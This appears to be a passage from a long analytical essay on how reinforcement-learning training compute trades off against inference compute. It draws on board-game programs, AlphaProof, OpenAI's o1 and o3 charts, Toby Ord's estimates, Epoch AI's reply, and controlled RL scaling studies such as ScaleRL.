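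The gain from training was not constant either. When Braun continued training, the rating levelled off at both 64 and 400 searches per move, and Braun expects that more training with the same method would add tens of points, not hundreds. At that stage a and r are both close to zero, while ten times more search still adds 137 points. Near the top of both curves, r depends mainly on which flattens first.

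*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formula for curves of this kind, which on logarithmic axes have nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends. The researchers fitted it to the first part of Neumann and Gros's Connect Four curves, and it predicted the rest accurately. It also worked for a curve with test-time compute on the horizontal axis. If performance follows such a curve for both training and test-time compute, a single value of r can hold only between one bend and the next.

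Training can also change how much a program gains from search. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that AlphaGo Zero's line of programs gained more from additional thinking time than conventional engines did. Braun found a similar effect with a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one. The smaller network was 176 points behind when both used 25 searches per move and 258 behind when both used 250, so the better network gained more from the same increase in search.

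The effect did not continue indefinitely. An even smaller network was about 420 points behind Braun's final model at 10,000 searches and about 380 behind at 100,000, and this change of about 40 points is well within the error of the matches. In Hex, r was nearly constant over the range Jones tested, but the chess results give reason to doubt that the same is true of other games.

### Search against a larger model

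The best-known comparisons of search with training are harder to turn into an exchange rate. Silver and colleagues rate AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, at 3,739 Elo. After forty days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was still nearly 700 points lower, so the training did not replace all the search that the older program used. This comparison gives no value for r because it includes only one amount of training for AlphaGo Zero.

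Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI who previously built poker programs, has often used poker to argue for inference compute. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), his slides for a Stanford course, Brown recalls that the annual competition between poker programs became a contest of ever larger models. In 2015 the program Claudico, from Brown's university, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Brown then discusses the importance of planning during play.

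Brown later built the first program to defeat top players at no-limit Texas hold'em. In an interview with the AI company Imbue (2023), Brown described the same imbalance in language models, with researchers putting great effort into scaling up training and model size while inference compute stayed fixed.

The hosts' notes to a later podcast interview with Brown, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, equate one unit of test-time compute with making the model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. The implied exchange rate depends on what a unit is. If it means ten times more inference, one order of magnitude of inference replaces three or four of model size, and the rate is between 0.25 and 0.33. If it means adding a search of 1,000 positions where there was none, three orders of magnitude of inference replace the same three or four, and the rate is between 0.75 and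 1.

Both calculations also use model size in place of training compute, and the two don't necessarily grow together. The comparison suggests that search can substitute for a lot of scaling, but it doesn't measure the exchange rate.

Braun provides a more exact comparison for model size. A network 13.2 times smaller than its teacher learned from stored games and search results. It was 291 points behind the teacher when both used 64 searches per move. With the teacher still at 64, the smaller network matched it by using about 850 searches per move, 13.3 times as many, at which point both players performed the same amount of arithmetic.

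On real hardware, the small network completed only 186 searches in the time the teacher took for 64, because managing the search tree takes time whatever the size of the network. With 186 searches, it was still 166 points behind the teacher. An exchange rate measured in operations can therefore differ greatly from one measured in seconds. The result is also weak evidence about training compute, because the small network relied on games generated with compute already spent on training another network.

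### AlphaProof and training at test time

Mathematical proof resembles a board game when a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaZero's method to Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies proofs. In the resulting system, AlphaProof, a 3-billion-parameter network suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the suggestions. If a step splits the goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them.

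The board-game programs started from random weights, but AlphaProof's network first learned to predict code and mathematical text, then to imitate human proofs in Lean. The main RL run then took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). A language model created the practice problems for RL by turning about a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, which took another 100,000 TPU-days. Counting that work as part of RL more than doubles the RL training compute.

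Hubert and colleagues tested snapshots from different stages of the RL run, each with a range of search budgets, on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Later snapshots needed far fewer simulations to solve the same share of problems. One could calculate an exchange rate from these results, as from Jones's, but Hubert and colleagues did not.

For some scores, no exchange rate between training and search exists. The final network solved about 30% of the problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier snapshots never reached that level, even with far more search. The equal-performance curve for 30% therefore has no points at those earlier stages, at least within the search budgets the team tried. In Hex, the trade-off ended once the search had shrunk to one node, because more training could not reduce it further.

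Hubert and colleagues also increased the compute that the finished system spent on each problem. The table gives the share it solved of past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average compute per problem | Method | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
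| 50 TPU-days | RL on the problem | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | RL on the problem | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The 360-fold increase from 2 minutes to 12 hours added about 4 percentage points per tenfold increase on both sets. The gains varied widely by subject. Over the whole table, the share of IMO problems solved rose from 38.6% to 75.7% in number theory, but from 11.2% to 20.3% in combinatorics. If training helped both subjects equally, r would be about four times higher in combinatorics, because additional inference compute improves results much less there.

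The last two rows use a different method, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time RL. For each hard problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler versions and generalisations. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants, updating its weights with the same RL method as in the main run. From 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days, the solve rate on both sets rose by about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, slightly faster than with search alone. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems this way, each after two to three days of training.

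Test-time RL uses the same operations as training, but it counts as inference compute here because AlphaProof has to repeat it for each new problem. The division is not always clear. The team could run the method on many target problems together, with all their variants in one pool, so practice for one problem might help with another. If the team kept the specialised network and used it on later problems, some of this compute would count as one-time training compute.

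The amounts are also large enough to matter. At 500 TPU-days each, 160 problems take as much compute as the entire main RL run.

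## The curves published for o1 and later reasoning models

The best-known estimate of the exchange rate for language models comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. Both plot the model's accuracy on AIME, with one answer per problem, against compute on a logarithmic scale. The left-hand chart shows the compute used for RL training, and the right-hand chart shows the compute used at test time. In both, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line.

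OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes. Ord could still tell that each covered almost exactly two orders of magnitude, and a later OpenAI version with relative compute values on the axes confirmed this. Relative values are enough to calculate a slope, but they don't give the actual number of operations, so the charts can't show whether the RL cost thousands or millions of dollars.

OpenAI also did not explain how it had varied the model's thinking time, or how long it let the partly trained models in the left-hand chart think. Outsiders could not easily reproduce the right-hand curve. ARC Prize noted in *OpenAI o1 results* that OpenAI had fixed the released model's test-time compute at one level instead of letting developers choose, and had shared no efficiency numbers.

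Another training curve appeared in the April 2025 livestream for o3, o1's successor. It shows o1's accuracy over three orders of magnitude of compute and o3's over one more. Ord reads accuracy as rising from about 26% to 88% along the whole curve. The presenters did not discuss the compute axis, but Epoch AI thinks it most likely shows RL compute alone. The model at the earliest point used a ten-thousandth of the compute of the finished o3 and still scored around 25%, which would be implausible if the axis included pre-training.

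The last part of this curve may reflect longer reasoning as well as more RL training. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its launch post that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by a further order of magnitude. If the o3 points come from longer reasoning than the o1 points, the curve overstates what the extra RL achieved by itself.

### From two slopes to an exchange rate

Ord reads the right-hand o1 chart as rising from roughly 20% to 80% and the left-hand chart as rising from about 33% to 66%, each over a hundredfold increase in compute. The table also includes the curve from the o3 livestream. Its last column shows the factor by which a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer.

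| Curve | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase | Growth in odds per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100x | 20% to 80% | 30 | 4.0x |
| o1, RL | 100x | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 2.0x |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000x | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 2.1x |

The RL slope is about half the inference slope, so RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute or 100 times more inference compute. This makes r about 0.5.

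Dividing the percentage points gives a somewhat smaller number:

r = 16.5 / 30 = 0.55

60 / 16.5 = 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300x

Ord's figure fits better if accuracy follows an S-curve, because the logarithm of the odds then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from 20% to 80%, which took the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from 33% to 66%, which took the odds from about 1:2 to about 2:1, a fourfold increase. Multiplying the odds by 16 therefore takes two hundredfold increases in RL compute, or 10,000x.

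The same readings give 4,300x or 10,000x, depending on the assumed shape of the curves. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with a similar problem in other RL tasks, where the usual score need not improve smoothly. They replaced the score with the minimum compute that any model in a family needs to reach it. Applying their approach to o1 would mean comparing how much RL compute and inference compute must each increase to raise accuracy from 33% to 66%. RL compute must increase 100x. Inference compute must increase about 13x if accuracy rises in a straight line between 20% and 80%, or about 10x if the log-odds do. Reading the inference curve at exactly 33% and 66% would make both assumptions unnecessary.

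Errors in reading the chart matter more than the choice of scale. Suppose the true RL curve went from 30% to 70%. On the log-odds scale, r would be 0.61, and matching 100 times more inference would take about 1,900 times more RL. If the curve went from 36% to 63%, r would be 0.40, and it would take about 100,000 times more RL. The two curves differ by six points at the start and seven at the end, but the required compute differs more than 50-fold because r is in an exponent. An AIME paper has 15 problems, so a single problem that goes from always wrong to always right adds almost seven points.

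The longer curve from the o3 livestream is somewhat reassuring because it spans four orders of magnitude, so errors in reading its ends matter less. Combined with the o1 inference slope, it gives an r of 0.52 (7,400x) in percentage points and 0.55 (4,500x) in log-odds. However, the o3 curve uses a different version of AIME, so this calculation combines slopes from two sets of problems.

Other results support the inference slope. Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in tokens also takes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 from about 20% to 80% on another set of AIME problems, and that several OpenAI models have roughly this slope on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. But he adds that some combinations of model, benchmark and inference method level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one. If 100 times more inference gained only 30 points on a benchmark, and a tenfold increase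 in RL compute still gained 16.5 points, r would be 1.1.

### Comparing models at the same number of tokens

If the model's answers got longer during RL, as DeepSeek's did, the left-hand chart may combine the effects of better training and longer thinking. Comparing two models over a range of token counts avoids this problem. The horizontal distance between their inference curves shows how many tokens the additional training replaces.

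Ord makes this comparison for o1 and o3. With ten times more RL and an r of 0.5, o3 should need about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and the curves are indeed about a factor of three apart. He finds the same gap between o3 and GPT-5, the next major model, on SWE-bench (real software problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

The o1 and o3 comparison is the more informative of the two because the presenters' chart gives the ratio of training compute. But any other improvement between the models also moves the curve to the left. If OpenAI had also found a training method that made each unit of RL compute three times as effective, o3 would have had the equivalent of 30 times as much RL compute as o1, rather than 10. The threefold saving in tokens would then imply an r of only 0.32.

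The units are also uncertain. Ord describes the horizontal axis as tokens, but OpenAI's launch post presents its comparison of o1 and o3 as cost against performance. If his chart also shows cost, part of the threefold saving could come from cheaper tokens.

GPT-5's agreement with an r of 0.5 adds little evidence for that value, because the argument is nearly circular. OpenAI has not said how much RL compute GPT-5 used, and Ord writes only that the result would fit a further tenfold increase over o3. If the increase was threefold, the same curves imply an r of 1, and if it was a hundredfold, they imply 0.24. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* says that the exact compute figures are uncertain, and that GPT-5 benefited from new post-training techniques and from OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training.

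A model's scores are also a poor guide to how much RL it had. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 operations for RL, less than 1% of its original base model's pre-training compute, yet its benchmark scores were comparable to those of o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning also scored well with under 10^20 operations of RL. Both had first learned to imitate worked solutions, many of them written by other reasoning models. Imitation can thus transfer the results of one company's RL to another company's model, and the second model's RL compute doesn't include what the first company used.

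Later launches have also included comparisons of scores and tokens. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 42.4% for that model and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also used substantially fewer output tokens, so its inference curve has clearly improved. But calculating r would also require the ratio of the two models' RL compute and enough points to measure the distance between their curves.

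### The estimate of a millionfold increase

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Ord uses the exchange rate to estimate that an equally large gain from RL alone would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

The estimate has two steps. Ord first assumes that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference, citing Jones and a 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. He then converts the inference into RL. A thousandfold increase in inference is three orders of magnitude, so with an r of 0.5 the equivalent increase in RL is

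3 / 0.5 = 6 orders of magnitude, or 1,000,000x

Jones's paper gives a lower figure than the one Ord attributes to it. In Hex, ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search, so 100 times more training replaces about 15 × 15 = 225 times more. That is 2.35 orders of magnitude, and dividing by 0.5 gives 4.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50,000x. The next table shows how the estimate depends on both assumptions.

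| Inference equal to 100x training | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000x | 32,000,000x | 1,000,000x | 100,000x |
| 225x | 760,000x | 50,000x | 8,300x |

Small errors in reading the o1 chart could produce any of the values of r in the table, yet the results range from about 8,000x to 32,000,000x. Ord's first step also uses Jones's figure to represent pre-training in language models, which is strange because the figure is an exchange rate for RL in a board game.

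The calculation also extends the RL curve well beyond the data. The published curve covers four orders of magnitude and ends at 88% on AIME, which leaves little room to measure further gains. No one knows whether the same trend would hold over the next six orders of magnitude on harder tasks.

Ord's practical conclusion depends less on the exact number. In November 2025, he estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because it started so small. By his conversion, this growth was worth about one GPT generation. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost of training by about a million.

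His example is Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs. A chart in xAI's launch video suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pre-training. Multiplying Grok 4's training compute by a million would mean replacing every GPU in the data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity. The lower estimate of 50,000x would require one new data centre for every four GPUs and about three months of the world's electricity. Neither is feasible, so correcting the figure from Hex does not make it feasible to get a GPT-sized gain by simply scaling up the RL of 2025.

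Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from increasing RL compute 10- or 100-fold beyond GPT-5, and then an end to cheap RL scaling. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) reported that more RL compute was still producing major gains in capability and that AI companies were focusing intensely on expanding it. Ord's forecast allowed for such gains, but it would be contradicted if they continued well after RL had become the largest part of the training cost.

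### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026. It agrees that for tasks a model can solve by thinking longer, more inference often seems more efficient than more RL. It disputes the estimated size of the difference and how long the resulting costs will last. The second objection concerns falling prices rather than r.

Epoch AI's first complaint about the size of the difference is that Ord reads slopes off a few points on axes without numbers, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The version with relative compute values fixes the axis problem, because the slopes need only ratios. The small number of points is still a serious weakness, because small reading errors change the result substantially.

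Epoch AI also argues that RL methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. Its example is ScaleRL, a training recipe from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues. ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, though at much smaller scales than o1's. If OpenAI's methods had improved as much and the inference slope had stayed the same, r would have doubled to about 1.

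At first, OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently because it was a small part of the total cost. But a more efficient method raises r only if it makes the RL curve steeper. If it just moves the curve to the left, a company gets the benefit once, and its next tenfold increase in RL compute is still worth only a threefold increase in inference compute.

Epoch AI also notes that much recent effort has gone into applying RL beyond mathematics and programming. This training counts toward total RL compute even if it doesn't raise AIME scores. A value of r from a mathematics benchmark would then underestimate the returns to RL in mathematics, because RL compute for mathematics grew by less than the total.

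Epoch AI notes in Ord's favour, in a footnote, that his estimates mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out other uses of inference compute, such as best-of-N sampling. Including them could raise the returns to inference and lower r. For o1 on AIME, voting gained far less per order of magnitude of compute than longer thinking did, so sampling would probably matter most on tasks where longer thinking has stopped helping or where a reliable selector is available.

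For some tasks, no amount of inference makes up for missing RL. Epoch AI gives the example of many of METR's long software tasks, which models could not do at all before further RL. A commenter on *How well does RL scale* makes a similar argument, suggesting that RL raises the level at which the inference curve flattens. The commenter asks whether Grok 4 before RL would match the finished model if it had 100 times more inference compute. An r of 0.5, applied literally, would imply that it could, since the finished model probably had at least 10,000 times more RL.

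Ord replied that RL improves performance at a given token count and also lets the model use much longer reasoning, and that most of the benefit comes from the longer reasoning. If so, 100 times more tokens would help the version without RL much less, because it hasn't learned to use them. An r of 0.5 therefore describes the benefit of more RL only for models that RL has already taught to reason at length, and it can't be used to work out the benefit of the first round of RL.

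The same commenter expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last three. This is compatible with Ord's argument, since the next thousandfold increase would require vastly more compute than the last one even if it gained just as many points.

### Training curves from Meta and Microsoft

Two other companies published RL curves in some detail in 2026. The curves make it more credible that scores keep rising with the logarithm of RL training compute, but neither set gives an exchange rate.

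Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) has curves showing that the reasoning model Muse Spark's pass@1 and pass@16 on its training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems not in the training data. Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of its reasoning. A rise in pass@16 on new problems would be stronger evidence, because a model can learn to solve its training problems in ways that don't work on others.

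The horizontal axis shows steps, which do not all take the same amount of compute. Meta penalised the model for long thinking during RL. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then gave longer answers again as its scores continued to rise. Other things being equal, a step takes less compute when answers are short, so a curve that is straight when plotted against steps would bend somewhat if plotted against compute.

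This pattern also shows that more RL can directly reduce inference compute. During the compression phase, a fixed thinking budget would not have constrained the model, and the trained model needed fewer tokens for problems it could already solve. Calculating an exchange rate for this phase would require Meta to report accuracy, training compute and token counts for each of several snapshots.

Meta also found that several agents working in parallel performed better than one agent thinking for longer, with similar waiting times. But ten agents that finish in the same time as one use roughly ten times the compute, so a chart of performance against waiting time doesn't show how fast performance rises with inference compute.

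The curves in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* show performance over thousands of RL steps on benchmarks including AIME 2025, SWE-bench Verified, and a hard set of recent programming problems. The company describes the gains as log-linear. Its model had not trained on examples of long reasoning before RL, so little of the improvement should come from imitating another reasoning model.

During the run, Microsoft AI raised the maximum length of an answer in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. The lower limit saved compute early on, when longer answers were rarely useful. By the end, the model could use up to 16 times as much inference compute per answer, so the rise in accuracy reflects both more training and longer reasoning.

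The reward also changed in a way that encouraged longer answers. For most of the run, Microsoft AI subtracted a penalty of

0.25 · ρ · (answer length / maximum length)

where ρ is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed. For a problem with a success rate of 80%, an 8,000-token answer cost 0.2 points of reward when the limit was 8,000 tokens and only 0.025 when it was 64,000. At 128,000 tokens, the company removed the penalty altogether. The penalty was always smaller for hard problems, so the model could afford to think about them for longer.

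The curve for mathematics and programming also combines several runs. When training became unstable, or when a better base model was ready, Microsoft AI collected about a million of the model's earlier solutions, trained a fresh copy on them and resumed RL from there. The final scores therefore include improvements in pre-training as well as RL, which makes it hard to interpret the slope of the curve as the gain from additional RL compute.

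A count of steps also leaves out the compute used on discarded problems, because the answers to them didn't contribute to any update. For each problem, the model first wrote 16 answers, and the training system discarded the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% were correct. Otherwise, the model completed a set of 128 answers, and a second filter kept only problems with a success rate of 10–80%. The filters kept the training problems at a suitable difficulty as the model improved, which may help explain why the gains lasted so long.

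### Why Hex has a higher exchange rate

The exchange rate is 1.18 in Hex and about 0.5 in Ord's reading of the o1 charts. Several differences between the two cases could explain the gap, but only one follows from arithmetic alone.

That difference is in what counts as training. The Hex rate applies to all of a program's training, while r for o1 and o3 covers only the RL added to an already expensive base model. In Ord's illustration, the step from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, an increase of 0.037 orders of magnitude. If it replaced three times more inference, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, the exchange rate for total training compute was

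0.48 / 0.037 = 13

By this measure, language models had a far better rate than Hex, but the rate falls as RL compute grows. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the rate is 0.64. As RL grows further, the rate approaches 0.48. The low rate for RL compute is therefore a poor guide to how worthwhile RL was in 2024 and 2025, but it becomes the relevant rate for total training compute when RL dominates.

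The curves also differ in the models they cover. The networks on Jones's curve get larger as training compute increases, while OpenAI's curves probably follow models of roughly fixed size through RL. Extra training tends to help less if the network can't grow with it, which could explain part of the gap. Testing this would require similar RL runs on language models of several sizes, counting all of each model's inference compute.

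Longer answers may explain more. In the comments on *How well does RL scale*, Ord points out that the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew roughly linearly during RL, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the length of an answer is proportional to the number of steps so far, n, the total compute after n steps is proportional to

1 + 2 + … + n ≈ n² / 2

A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times more steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if answers stayed the same length. Removing this effect would double r from 0.5 to 1, close to the rate in Hex, where Jones used a 64-node search throughout training.

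DeepSeek's measurements support the assumption about length, but neither Ord nor the commenters tested the effect on the slope. Longer answers also raise scores directly, which makes the RL curve steeper. With linear growth, 100 times more RL compute would make the answers ten times longer. On the right-hand o1 chart, ten times more thinking raises the score by about 30 points, almost as much as the full 33-point gain on the left-hand chart. If o1's answers grew like this and OpenAI didn't limit how long each snapshot could think, RL would have raised scores very little at a fixed answer length. The comparison of o1 and o3 at equal token counts suggests RL raised them more than that, so this extreme case is probably wrong.

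Ord originally attributed the poor returns to RL to how little information each attempt provides. One commenter objected that a constant disadvantage can't explain a flatter slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute to learn the same amount, its curve would be four orders of magnitude further to the right but just as steep. Ord accepted that the explanation didn't quite fit. For the curve to flatten, the information per unit of compute has to fall as training continues, which would happen if answers grew longer.

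The slope could also fall because the model runs out of useful problems. Self-play in Hex always produces new games against an opponent of the right strength. For language models, companies could at first increase RL compute much more cheaply than they could write or collect new problems, so some of the extra compute may have caused overfitting. The same commenter expects this to improve as spending on data catches up with spending on compute. The large problem sets and difficulty filters used to train MAI-Thinking-1 fit this expectation, but Microsoft AI's curves don't isolate their effect on the slope.

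A low r may also reflect good returns to inference rather than poor returns to training. In Hex, training makes the tree search more effective by improving the network, but the search procedure stays the same, whereas RL taught o1 how to use its thinking time, including noticing mistakes and trying a different approach. If RL steepens the inference curve in this way, it lowers r even as it makes the model more capable.

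The commenter who raised the problem with the slope thinks the effect Ord found is real but smaller than he estimated. Ord calculated that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pre-training for the same gain. The commenter guesses 1.5 to 2 times as many, and closer to equal if answer length stays fixed. If r is 1.5 for pre-training, as Ord assumes, a ratio of 1.5 to 2 implies an r between 0.75 and 1 for RL.

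## Controlled studies of how performance grows with RL training

OpenAI's charts for o1 give an RL slope for one undisclosed recipe. Several research groups have since published RL curves along with their settings and compute, which let readers see what changes the training slope a in the exchange rate r = a/b. Most of these experiments varied only training compute, so they measure a but not b.

### The ScaleRL curve

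Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL recipes for language models. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though Khatri's team had newer chips. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 training steps, they had the model answer each test problem 16 times and used its average pass rate as the score.

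The pass rate climbed quickly for roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours. After that, it closely followed the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

where C is the RL compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. With the recipe the team settled on, ScaleRL, the fit gave A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and a Cmid of about 2,500 GPU-hours. The model makes 90% of its gain by the time (C/Cmid)^B reaches 9, which takes about 8,000 GPU-hours.

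For the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it correctly predicted the rest. The fitted values imply that the model had already made 93% of its total improvement by then, and that the second 50,000 GPU-hours brought it to 98%.

Such predictions depend heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, and one fitted from 5,000 GPU-hours onwards predicted 74%. The S-curve predicted 64.5% for both ranges. Three repeats of a shorter run produced ceilings less than 0.02 from their average, so the team treats differences between recipes smaller than 0.02 as noise.

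### What moves the ceiling

Some changes to the recipe raise the ceiling, A, while others mainly help the model approach the same ceiling sooner. The table shows the fitted values for ScaleRL and three variations.

| Version | Ceiling A | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answer limit of 32,000 tokens, up from 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
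| Batch size of 2,048, up from 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Meta's Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling, so a short experiment would have favoured shorter answers and smaller batches. The larger model performed better throughout and passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute.

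Numerical precision also affected the ceiling. The program that generates answers and the program that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight updates, also raised it considerably. The way Khatri and colleagues averaged the loss, rescaled the rewards or penalised long answers mostly affected speed.

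These categories depend on the rest of the recipe. When the team undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, nearly all versions had the same ceiling within the margin of error. Even restoring the old loss function only reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model by this stage, but it helped again on Scout.

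Khatri and colleagues varied the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32, with the batch size fixed, and saw almost no effect. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, went up to 2,048 and found that the number matters over this wider range. Their experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models. Runs with few answers per problem improved quickly and levelled off early, while runs with more answers started slowly and kept improving for longer. The best number therefore grew with the compute budget before levelling off. A developer who chooses the best settings for each budget gets a curve that keeps rising after any single low-compute run has flattened, and therefore a higher r.

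Wilhelm found that runs with roughly equal total RL compute reached different scores depending on how they divided that compute among the stages of RL. These experiments don't measure how scores grow with total RL compute. They do imply that if the division changes between points on a curve of score against RL compute, part of the curve's slope comes from that change.

### What a ceiling does to r

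Let q be the share of the total gain that the model has already made. Differentiating the ScaleRL formula with respect to the natural logarithm of C gives

slope = (A − R₀) · B · q · (1 − q)

Raising A or B makes the curve steeper at a given q, which can raise r, but reducing Cmid only moves the curve to the left.

The product q(1 − q) is 0.25 halfway up the curve and 0.09 once the model has made 90% of its gain. Suppose r is 0.5 at the halfway point and the inference slope stays the same throughout. At 90%, it is

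r = 0.5 · 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.18

At this rate, ten times more RL replaces 10^0.18, or 1.5 times, more inference, down from about three times.

Even 1.5 is too high for a full tenfold increase, because the slope keeps falling as compute grows. With ScaleRL's B of 1.92, ten times more compute takes the model from 90% to 99.9% of its gain, only a quarter of the improvement expected from the slope at 90%. The extra RL then replaces about a 1.1-fold increase in inference.

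The calculation assumes that more inference compute still improves performance when more RL training barely does. If the test itself set the ceiling, for instance because some problems had wrong answer keys, the ceiling would also limit the gains from inference, and r would not have to fall. ScaleRL's ceilings are at least partly specific to each run, since a larger batch or a larger model raised them on the same kind of problems. But Khatri and colleagues did not test whether giving the finished model more compute per question would also raise them.

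The inference slope b can also fall close to zero. In *e3* (2025), existing reasoning models gained almost nothing when their token limit at test time rose from 16,000 to 32,000, beyond the lengths they had trained with. In that range, r would be very high.

### Straight lines and S-curves

A ceiling does not show up in every study. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied RL to 63 models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They measured the error rate L on 500 held-back mathematics problems and found that it followed

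log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

where N is the model's size, k is the rate at which it learns and E sets its starting level. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by 10^−k. If k were 0.1, for example, an error rate of 50% would fall to 40% and then to 32%. The only ceiling in this formula is a perfect score. If inference compute reduced the error rate in the same way, with an exponent of m, r would be k/m at every point on the curve.

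Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. The researchers describe this with

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N)

where Kmax is the highest possible learning rate in this sense and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. Values fitted to the smaller models predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's progress well, and Meta's Llama 3 models followed the same formula. If the inference slope is the same for all sizes, r should therefore rise with model size and then level off.

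These results are weak evidence against a ceiling below 100%. Tan and colleagues trained on about 50,000 problems in batches of 512, so each pass through the data took about 100 steps, while ScaleRL's longest run took 7,400. An S-curve that hasn't flattened is easy to mistake for a power law, as Khatri and colleagues' failed power-law fits show.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a shortage of problems, one proposed explanation for o1's shallow RL slope, hurts RL. With the total amount of training fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times made no significant difference. Repeating it 100 times led to overfitting.

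Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of curve directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained the 14-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in a second run they added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted an S-curve and a log-linear law, which is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, to the first 200 steps. They then continued both runs to step 350, which brought the total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps.

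The two fits were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions for mathematics were more reliable than those for coding and planning. The test is also short, since doubling the compute covers only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

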